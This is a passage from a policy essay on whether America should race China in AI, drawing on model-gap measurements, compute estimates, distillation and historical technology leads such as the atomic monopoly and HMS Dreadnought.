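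A government's view of the danger affects whether it would join a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. If both think that losing control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest, including the one that is behind. If the state that is behind sees a chance to overtake and worries less about catastrophe, it races while the leader pauses. The model does not show which case describes China, and its results depend on assumptions such as a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. But if Graylin and colleagues are right about Chinese priorities, China would at present be more likely to respond to a lone American pause by racing than by pausing too.

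Beijing might respond differently to an offer of equal limits, and its hostile reaction to Amodei's proposal is weak evidence either way, because that plan was partly meant to keep China behind. His essay asked companies to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips from China. The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wondered what cooperation on safety would look like if America also restricted China's access to compute. However, Beijing had not offered to slow down itself. In Shanghai, several Chinese participants told Graylin they would support an international standard for safety tests, but they doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. Ten days after Beijing's rebuke, the two governments opened a dialogue on AI,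 according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

### How one side's speed affects the other's

American speed might change Chinese speed through a security dilemma, a situation in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. In AI it could develop like this:

1. American officials don't know what Chinese laboratories will be able to build in two years, so they speed up as a precaution.
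2. Chinese officials see the faster progress but can't be sure of the motive. A model that finds flaws in American networks in order to repair them could also find flaws in Chinese ones in order to attack them.
3. They prepare for the worst and put more money into chips and models.
4. American officials take that spending as proof that China was racing all along, and speed up again.

Two governments can push each other to accelerate even if neither wants to dominate the other. The lead may end up about where it started, and both may have less time for testing. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that this problem, the security dilemma, is worst when states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones and when attackers have the advantage. General-purpose AI meets the first condition, and anyone who believes that the first superintelligence will dominate everyone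 else will think it meets the second. But the dilemma only arises between states that mainly want to be safe. If one wants to dominate, the other's restraint helps it do so.

Talk of an AI race could help start one. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, points out that Chinese leaders also hear the warnings that American companies address to Washington. If they come to believe that the country in second place will be permanently subjugated, they will have to catch up or stop the leader, perhaps by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. Werner's reasoning is sound, but her prediction has not yet come true in its strong form. American executives have talked this way for years, and on Chan's evidence Beijing still hasn't adopted the idea of a race to AGI. Critics can't argue both that China isn't racing and that race talk has already made it race, but they can fairly warn that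 such talk may yet do so.

China's response to export controls is easier to see. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another of DigiChina's contributors, notes that Beijing's 2021 plan, drafted before the main controls, treated chips as one development priority among many, while the new plan stresses self-reliance and breaking bottlenecks. In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, the third such fund in a decade. But the first two came before Washington's sweeping controls of October 2022, so the controls seem to have strengthened an existing ambition.

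Defenders of the race argument can say the same about AI as a whole. China published its plan to lead the world in 2017, and in 2018 Xi called AI a means of winning the initiative in global technological competition. American talk of a race to AGI became common only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so it can't have created those ambitions. Western progress may still have encouraged them. Chan notes that the 2017 plan came the year after AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go. China can also speed up or slow down its pursuit of even a long-standing ambition.

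American progress also helps China directly, by showing what works. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist of the Chinese company Tencent, said that once a technical path "is validated, Chinese teams can rapidly replicate" it. Copying and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, help them do so. In the earlier example, a country eight months ahead stopped for a year and ended up four months behind. But suppose the rival slows to half speed once it has no one to follow. It then draws level after eight months and gains only two more months in the remaining four, so the country that stopped ends up two months behind instead of four. The same effect reduces the gain from acceleration, because a faster leader gives the follower more to copy.

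### Three fears from the last century

Governments have had to judge a secretive rival's intentions before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier, and the German army started a uranium project that September. But by early 1942 the army had decided a bomb would come too late to affect the war. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, much the same, and Speer kept only a modest research effort going. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project two months later.

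British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large programme to build a bomb. The Americans were convinced only in November, when a scientific mission travelling with the Allied armies found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of the year. Almost everyone else stayed, partly because the war against Japan and distrust of the Soviet Union had given the project other purposes. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

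The "missile gap" began with the Soviet Union's first successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and the launch of the satellite Sputnik that October. A year after the missile test, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the gap because American spy planes had found no such force. But the planes had photographed only part of the country, and he wanted to keep the flights secret.

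Satellites began sending back film in August 1960. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four. The United States was ahead, partly because it had been trying to catch up with a Soviet lead that did not exist, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev responded dangerously in 1962 by sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his own shortage.

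American restraint did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned them but provided for no routine inspections. Within about two years the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories, to develop biological weapons in secret. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

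In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. The US government voiced its suspicions publicly in 1980, but Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were breaking the ban on such weapons too. But restarting the American programme would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax, and vaccines, intelligence and inspections would have done more.

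### Signs that would have told them apart

Physical evidence was the best guide to the German atomic bomb and Soviet missile programmes. Making the material for an atomic bomb took enormous factories, and the early Soviet missiles needed large launch sites and railway lines. Once someone could search the likely locations, finding none of these was evidence against a large programme. It would have been much weaker evidence against a biological weapons programme, which the Soviet Union could run in buildings that looked like vaccine plants.

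Scientists' behaviour also provided clues. During the war Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist working in Britain, checked the lecture lists of German universities and found most of the physicists teaching in their usual places. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and he was right. Public statements were much less reliable. Khrushchev boasted of missiles he didn't have, and Soviet officials denied the existence of some of their weapons. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on Xi's speeches about safety or Wu's about superintelligence.

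AI resembles both the missiles and the biological weapons. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect the most powerful systems to need industrial facilities large enough to be conspicuous. Satellites can find a big data centre, much as they found missile sites, but they can't show whether it is being used to serve customers or to train a more capable model. Goldstein and Salib accept that even after an agreement each country would worry that the other was racing in secret, so they want the two to give each other access to information about their best models. The lack of such access helped the Soviet Union hide its biological weapons.

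Chan proposes three signs that Beijing has begun an all-out race: it imports as many advanced Nvidia chips as it can, takes over companies' data centres to run them as a single system, and moves from open models to closed ones. He found none of these in February 2026. The Five-Year Plan has since called for a national computing network, although Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees this as an attempt to get more out of scarce chips.

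It has become less clear whether China will keep its AI models open. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that month that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Such limits would be stronger evidence of a race than any speech, but they might also be a response to America's own export controls. The evidence would be stronger if Beijing also began to buy every foreign chip it could get, or took control of Alibaba's data centres.

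## Measuring the lead and how long it lasts

Johnson warned that America would lose its "edge" but did not say what the edge consisted of. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander divides the contest into computing power, models, and the applications people build with them. A country can be far ahead in one and level in another, and some advantages are much easier for a rival to copy than others.

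### Counting the gap in months

A lead in months is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lead over open-weight models as of December 3, using an index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind on this measure. Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368.

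The size of the lead depends on the day it is measured. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and released its weights on November 4. The lead was 52 days on October 23, 64 on November 4 and 93 by December 3, although neither model had changed. A lead measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops.

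Raschka compared open models with closed ones, not China with America. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as the Chinese one, but that lag doesn't measure America's overall position. The open-model gap approximates China's position only because a Chinese company makes the best open model and the leading American companies keep theirs closed. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, the gap between open and closed models could widen while China's models kept improving.

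In April 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek reported results that placed the model about two months behind, using benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) that it had chosen itself.

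CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model solves half the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about twelve times as high. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

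The results behind that average vary widely. In three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek scored 96% or 97%, within three points of GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A test on which both models score near 100% cannot show much of a gap, so a developer who picks such tests will look close to the leader. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

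Private tests usually show a larger gap than public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds open ones four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them, which makes their models score better than they would on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average gap of four months between open and closed models from January 2026. Gaps from different periods are also hard to compare because the tests in common use change. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, treats 2022 to 2024 as a separate era, when four benchmarks helped define the state of the art.

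In cybersecurity the gap has been somewhat wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026, six to seven months behind. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In December AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated networks and found it comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held.

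Some test results don't measure the lead in months. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that a joint British and American test in July gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 32.2% for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Converting that gap into months would require knowing when American models passed 32%.

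Forecasts of the gap deserve caution too. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year. In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, and found that it still lagged behind American models.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, two months before it released a model of the same class for general use. Caution can also make the public lead look smaller than the real one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) mentions a release that OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 over safety concerns. Chinese companies have unreleased models as well, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public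 one. American companies probably have more of them, because they have more compute to train models they don't sell.

### What a month is worth

Even an exact figure in months can mislead, because the amount of progress in a month changes. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025, METR found that this length was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, it reported that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks.

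If the doubling time is d months, a leader who is g months ahead can handle tasks 2^(g ÷ d) times as long as the follower can:

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times as long | 1.8 times as long |
| 7 months | 2 times as long | 3.8 times as long |

In March 2025 the best models could manage tasks of about an hour, and a model three months behind would have managed about 45 minutes. By November 2026 the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. On the new trend, a model three months behind would manage about 15 hours, and one seven months behind would manage about seven hours. China could therefore have been three months behind in both years even as the gap in task length grew from about 15 minutes to about 12 hours.

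The calculation assumes that the follower is on the same curve as the leader, only later. Chinese models may do worse on long tasks than this assumes, if CAISI's programming test is a guide. A larger ratio also doesn't always make a lead more useful. If a job takes ten hours, a model that can handle 15-hour tasks may do it nearly as well as one that can handle 27-hour tasks.

### Computing power, electricity and use

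America's lead in compute is much larger than its lead in models. Parrack estimates the compute lead at about nine to one and argues that it is large enough to allow pacing. Alexander estimated it at ten to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, traced where chips ended up and found that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which is also roughly seven to one.

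These totals are somewhat uncertain because Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries and smuggled chips go unreported. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Analysts usually convert different chips into Nvidia H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds, but a chip's memory and its connections to other chips also affect how much useful work it does.

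A national total is also a poor measure of how fast any one company does research. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Because doubling the machines doesn't double the pace of research, he thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. So a nine-to-one national advantage in compute may make research at a leading company less than twice as fast. The national advantage matters more when a country wants to run many copies of a model at once, for its economy or its armed forces. China could reduce its disadvantage in research by pooling its companies' chips, which Chan proposed as one sign of an all-out race.

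The largest sites differ even more than the totals. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12%, so even the high estimate leaves it far smaller than Colossus 2. But a country can spread its work over several sites, and Cottier and Bye name two others in China that are probably as large.

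Chip production suggests that the gap in compute will last. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the speed of each chip and concludes that Huawei will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. China has more compute than that ratio suggests, partly because it also has Nvidia chips. But Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. There is a gap in spending too. Chan told a congressional committee that Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

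A government can lose this lead by allowing chip exports to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is also adding more new supply. Yew and Wen (2026), in *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race*, think this could help it narrow the gap in AI. For now, spare power mostly lets China run less efficient chips. It would matter much more if China solved its chip shortage while American companies had chips they couldn't yet connect to the grid.

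Beijing is relying mainly on adoption, which may matter most to economic growth but has no agreed measure. Different measures can favour different countries. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights could let other companies run the model on their own machines. When a Chinese model runs in an American data centre, it adds to China's share of use but relies on American compute.

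### How a lead leaks

The knowledge that something can be done leaks fastest. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that o1 improved with more training and more time to work on each problem. It kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, an open model of the same kind, 130 days after the o1 preview. Its researchers had found that rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics and programming could produce long chains of reasoning. They still had to do the research, but they knew which direction was worth funding.

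DeepSeek then published R1's method and weights, so American companies could learn from it too. Published research spreads knowledge in both directions. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading models, in an open paper in 2017, and DeepSeek has published its own ways of reducing the memory a model needs. Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they move. Wang notes that higher pay and better access to compute draw many Chinese researchers to America. Some go back, such as Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before he joined Tencent.

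American companies complain most about distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. On September 8 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

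Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, two months before the agencies' accusation, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is common, as they said, and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic, in *2028*, also credits the Chinese companies' talent and their use of loopholes in export controls. Because Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, its acknowledgment of their talent is more credible than its criticism of them.

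A rival that copies a model through distillation stays behind, because it can start only once the stronger model is available. Stealing the weights would let it catch up at once. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, describes 38 ways to attack a company that holds them, from bribing staff to breaking in through suppliers' software. It sets out five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand most operations by the most capable states. The researchers thought companies would need government help to reach that level. Parrack writes that companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state, and calls a lead that a rival could take overnight "functionally illusory". That is true of a lead in models, but a thief would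 still need chips to run the stolen model and would not automatically know how to build its successor.

### Leads that lasted for decades

Some technological leads have survived both publication and theft. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published work on how edges scatter radio waves, which became the theory behind stealth aircraft. A Lockheed engineer used a translation to calculate which shapes would reflect the least radar, and the American F-117 entered service in 1983. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, did not enter service until 2017, even though Serbian forces had shot down an F-117 in 1999 and Chinese hackers had stolen files on later American stealth aircraft.

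In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that such delays occur because modern weapons have become so complex that copying them takes industrial skills and experience that drawings don't contain. An engineer who knows the right shape for an aircraft still has to produce its coatings and engines, build the whole aircraft to tiny tolerances, and test it for years.

Chip lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light, is a similar case. The Dutch company ASML delivered its first machine using extreme ultraviolet light in 2010 and is still the only company that sells them. The machines produce the light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin with a laser every second, and very smooth mirrors direct it onto the chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced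 the light but had not made working chips. China was also behind on the previous generation. ASML began selling those machines in the mid-2000s, and China's largest chip maker was testing a domestic version in 2025.

A finished AI model is much easier to copy than an ASML chip-making machine, because it is a file and rivals can reproduce some of its ability by training their own models on its answers. But companies train and run models on chips that only ASML's machines can make efficiently. America and its allies therefore have a lead in models that lasts months, while their lead in chip-making may last many years.

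### Whether a faster leader pulls its rivals along

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* points out that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. The institute, which campaigns for Trump's policies, argues that distillation (training on the outputs of American models) explains the steady lag better than independent innovation does. If so, Chinese models will also improve faster when American companies speed up.

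A simple model, with invented numbers, helps to test this. Suppose the leader improves by L points a month and the follower by r points through its own work. The follower also copies a fraction k of the gap each month. The gap stops changing when the two are moving at the same speed, which happens when it reaches

gap = (L − r) ÷ k.

With k at one tenth, the gap settles as follows:

| Case | Leader's pace | Follower's own pace | Gap in points | Gap in months |
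|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 40 | 4 |
| Only the leader's own work speeds up | 20 | 6 | 140 | 7 |
| Both sides' own work speeds up | 20 | 12 | 80 | 4 |
| Follower only copies, slow leader | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Follower only copies, fast leader | 20 | 0 | 200 | 10 |

The follower ends up advancing as fast as the leader in every row of the table, so a faster leader does speed up its rival. But speeding up also widens the leader's lead in ability, even when the gap in months stays the same. Critics of acceleration are right that the rival's speedup offsets some of the leader's gain, but it doesn't offset all of it.

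A steady lag in months does not show how much of China's progress comes from copying. A country that only copied would stay the same number of months behind, but so would one whose own research sped up along with the leader's, perhaps because both were buying more chips and using AI to write their code. There is evidence of both copying, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day, and independent work, such as DeepSeek's published methods. The lag has also not been perfectly steady, since AISI saw the gap in cybersecurity narrow between 2025 and the summer of 2026.

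A better test began in November 2026, when, according to the technology commentator Michael Parekh, Washington and the American companies moved to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, leaks from America had probably been limiting the gap. It will be hard to tell which leak mattered most, because a Chinese company that loses access to Claude's answers may lose its rented chips in the same month.

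## What technological leads have been worth

A lead that rivals will eventually copy can still be worth having if its holder gets something out of it first. That takes more than an invention. A lead has to pass through five steps:

1. Invention: a country has something its rival lacks.
2. Production: it makes enough of the thing to matter.
3. Adoption: its armed forces or firms learn to use it, and change how they work.
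4. Effect: the rival loses, gives way or holds back when it otherwise wouldn't have.
5. Lasting result: some of the gain survives once the rival has the invention too.

Warnings that China might reach AGI first concern only the invention, but a country can lose or keep its lead at any later step, such as production. Gilli and Gilli describe how the Walker spy ring helped the Soviet navy learn how American shipyards made quiet submarine propellers. Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them, so the United States kept its lead even though the invention had leaked. That lead lasted until the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union better machines in the early 1980s.

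### Four years with the only atomic bombs

Between July 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The bomb probably shortened the Second World War, and it may have spared both sides the invasion that American commanders had planned for November 1945. Astral Codex Ten overstates the effect when it credits this "brief moment of dominance" with winning the war. Germany had surrendered before the first test, and Japan was already losing badly. Japan surrendered six days after the bombing of Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had declared war on it in the same week as the bombing, and historians still disagree about which mattered more.

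After the war, American leaders expected the bomb to give them leverage over Stalin. But when Secretary of State James Byrnes met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London in September 1945, Molotov joked about the bomb and conceded very little. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, partly because America would have kept its bombs until the plan's last stage. David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force, because he feared a war, but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak.

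Production was also slow. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. By mid-1948 it had 50, all unassembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. That summer Stalin cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, and many people took them for atomic bombers, although they couldn't carry the weapon. Western aircraft defeated the blockade by flying in food and coal for nearly eleven months. The atomic monopoly had not deterred Stalin from blockading Berlin or imposing communist governments across eastern Europe, and it did not prevent the communist victory in China's civil war.

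Defenders of the race argument can point out that Soviet forces never shot down the Berlin airlift's transport planes or marched into Western Europe, and that the bomb made it easier for Truman to cut the US armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years. The bomb may deserve some of the credit for Soviet restraint, but the Soviet Union was also exhausted after losing some 27 million people in the war. Claims of success from this period are hard to check. Truman later said he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

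A few people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. In May 1949, an American military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. It did not expect the attack to bring about a surrender on its own, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

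The American nuclear monopoly ended on August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had given Soviet agents the design, and the American government had published a general account of the project in 1945. The historian David Holloway thinks spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. But Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, work that Stalin had made a national priority two weeks after Hiroshima. The American success therefore showed the Soviet Union that a bomb could be built and gave it a reason to hurry.

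American officials badly misjudged how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, suggested it could take up to 20 years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought 1953 was the most likely date. Two scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had come much closer in 1944, when they guessed three or four years. Truman responded to the Soviet test by ordering work on a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

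America's four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted far longer than any lead now claimed in AI models. It ended the war with Japan sooner and probably made the Soviets somewhat more cautious, but it won few concessions. Anyone who expects more from an AI lead of a few months has to explain what would be different this time. One difference might be the speed of production. A company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a new model as soon as it has finished training, while America took three years to accumulate 50 bombs.

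### HMS Dreadnought

A new weapon can also devalue its owner's existing strength. In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought. It had ten heavy guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and its turbines made it about three knots faster. It outclassed every other battleship afloat, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. Admiral Sir Frederick Richards complained that the existing fleet was now "morally scrapped and labelled obsolete".

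German designers had to start again, and their first comparable ship entered service in October 1909, nearly three years later. But Germany now had to match a handful of new ships instead of the dozens that Britain had built over decades. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that this change helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

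Copying was also easier then. According to Gilli and Gilli, an industrial country could learn the principles of a new weapon from abroad, and its main difficulty was finding the money to build in quantity. In 1905 most of the Japanese navy's warships came from British yards. Japan spent years buying foreign ships, testing them and improving on them, and by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships larger and faster than their British counterparts.

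Britain defended building HMS Dreadnought, its first all-big-gun battleship, by arguing that other countries would soon build such ships anyway, and this was largely true. Congress had authorised two American battleships on the same principle in March 1905, and Japan had begun one that May, though it ran short of heavy guns and finished the ship with a mixture. Waiting would have preserved the value of Britain's old fleet for perhaps two or three years. Going first gave Britain an early lead in the new ships, which it kept. When war came in August 1914, it had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. That margin came from shipyards and taxes, because the design itself had given Britain a lead of less than three years.

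The larger fleet proved valuable because it kept the German navy in port for most of the war and enforced a blockade that Germany could not break. Germany turned instead to submarines, which came close to cutting off Britain's supplies in the spring of 1917. Dreadnought itself never sank a battleship, and its one notable success was ramming a submarine in 1915.

America may be in a similar position today, since it has more invested than China in aircraft carriers and crewed fighters. If AI could make swarms of cheap drones good enough to defeat them, hastening their development could hurt America more than China. An American official could answer, as the British did, that someone will build the drones anyway. That would be a reason to build them and to work on defences against them, but Britain's experience doesn't show that being first would leave America better off than it is now.

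### Who gains from a general technology

AI is closer to electricity, which changed most industries, than to battleships or bombs, which have few uses. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that invents such a general-purpose technology often isn't the one that gains most from it. These technologies have many uses, keep improving, and pay off fully only when other machines and working methods change to suit them. Ding expects power to go to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy fastest, while many scholars expect it to go to whichever country dominates the newest industries.

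Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because it trained many ordinary engineers, some of them at evening lectures, who put machinery into one trade after another. In the second, Germany had the best chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. It never did, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely and quickly through the American economy. He also tests the theory statistically by comparing countries' training in software engineering with their use of computers.

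*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), by Drezner, Wei and colleagues, collects critical reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. He adds that the benefits take decades to arrive, longer than any politician plans for, and that Ding says little about who would resist the changes. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want a way to identify which institutions spread a technology well without inferring it from the result.

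David Kang argues instead that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, because it had far fewer people and put off economic reform. China has four times America's population and could match its total output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its economy reached 71% of the size of America's and its output per person reached about 85% of America's. China's economy is now about 65% of the size of America's. Ding's figures show that Japan was a serious competitor, but not that computers made the difference. Japan's property and stock markets crashed after 1990, and the effects of the crash are hard to separate from those of slow computerisation.

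In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Dafoe apply the same idea to armed forces. They expect a general technology to change warfare through many small uses and to raise the output of the factories that supply the military, with both effects taking decades. Their test case is electricity. Practical generators appeared in the 1870s, but electricity's full effect on manufacturing came only in the 1920s. Navies used it for searchlights, for radio and to fire a ship's guns together from one central position. By 1914, about half of Britain's battle fleet could fire its guns this way. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak, and its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe think this weakness is why Russia never got the full military benefit.

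The Second World War also suggests that civilian industry matters. Prasad and Welch point out that Germany and Japan began the war with better forces and some better weapons, but American car factories then helped produce tanks and aircraft in numbers the Axis could not match. They see this as a reason to develop AI quickly, because AI would strengthen the economy behind the army. The example supports their case for a strong economy better than their case for being first, since neither the car nor the assembly line was a secret.

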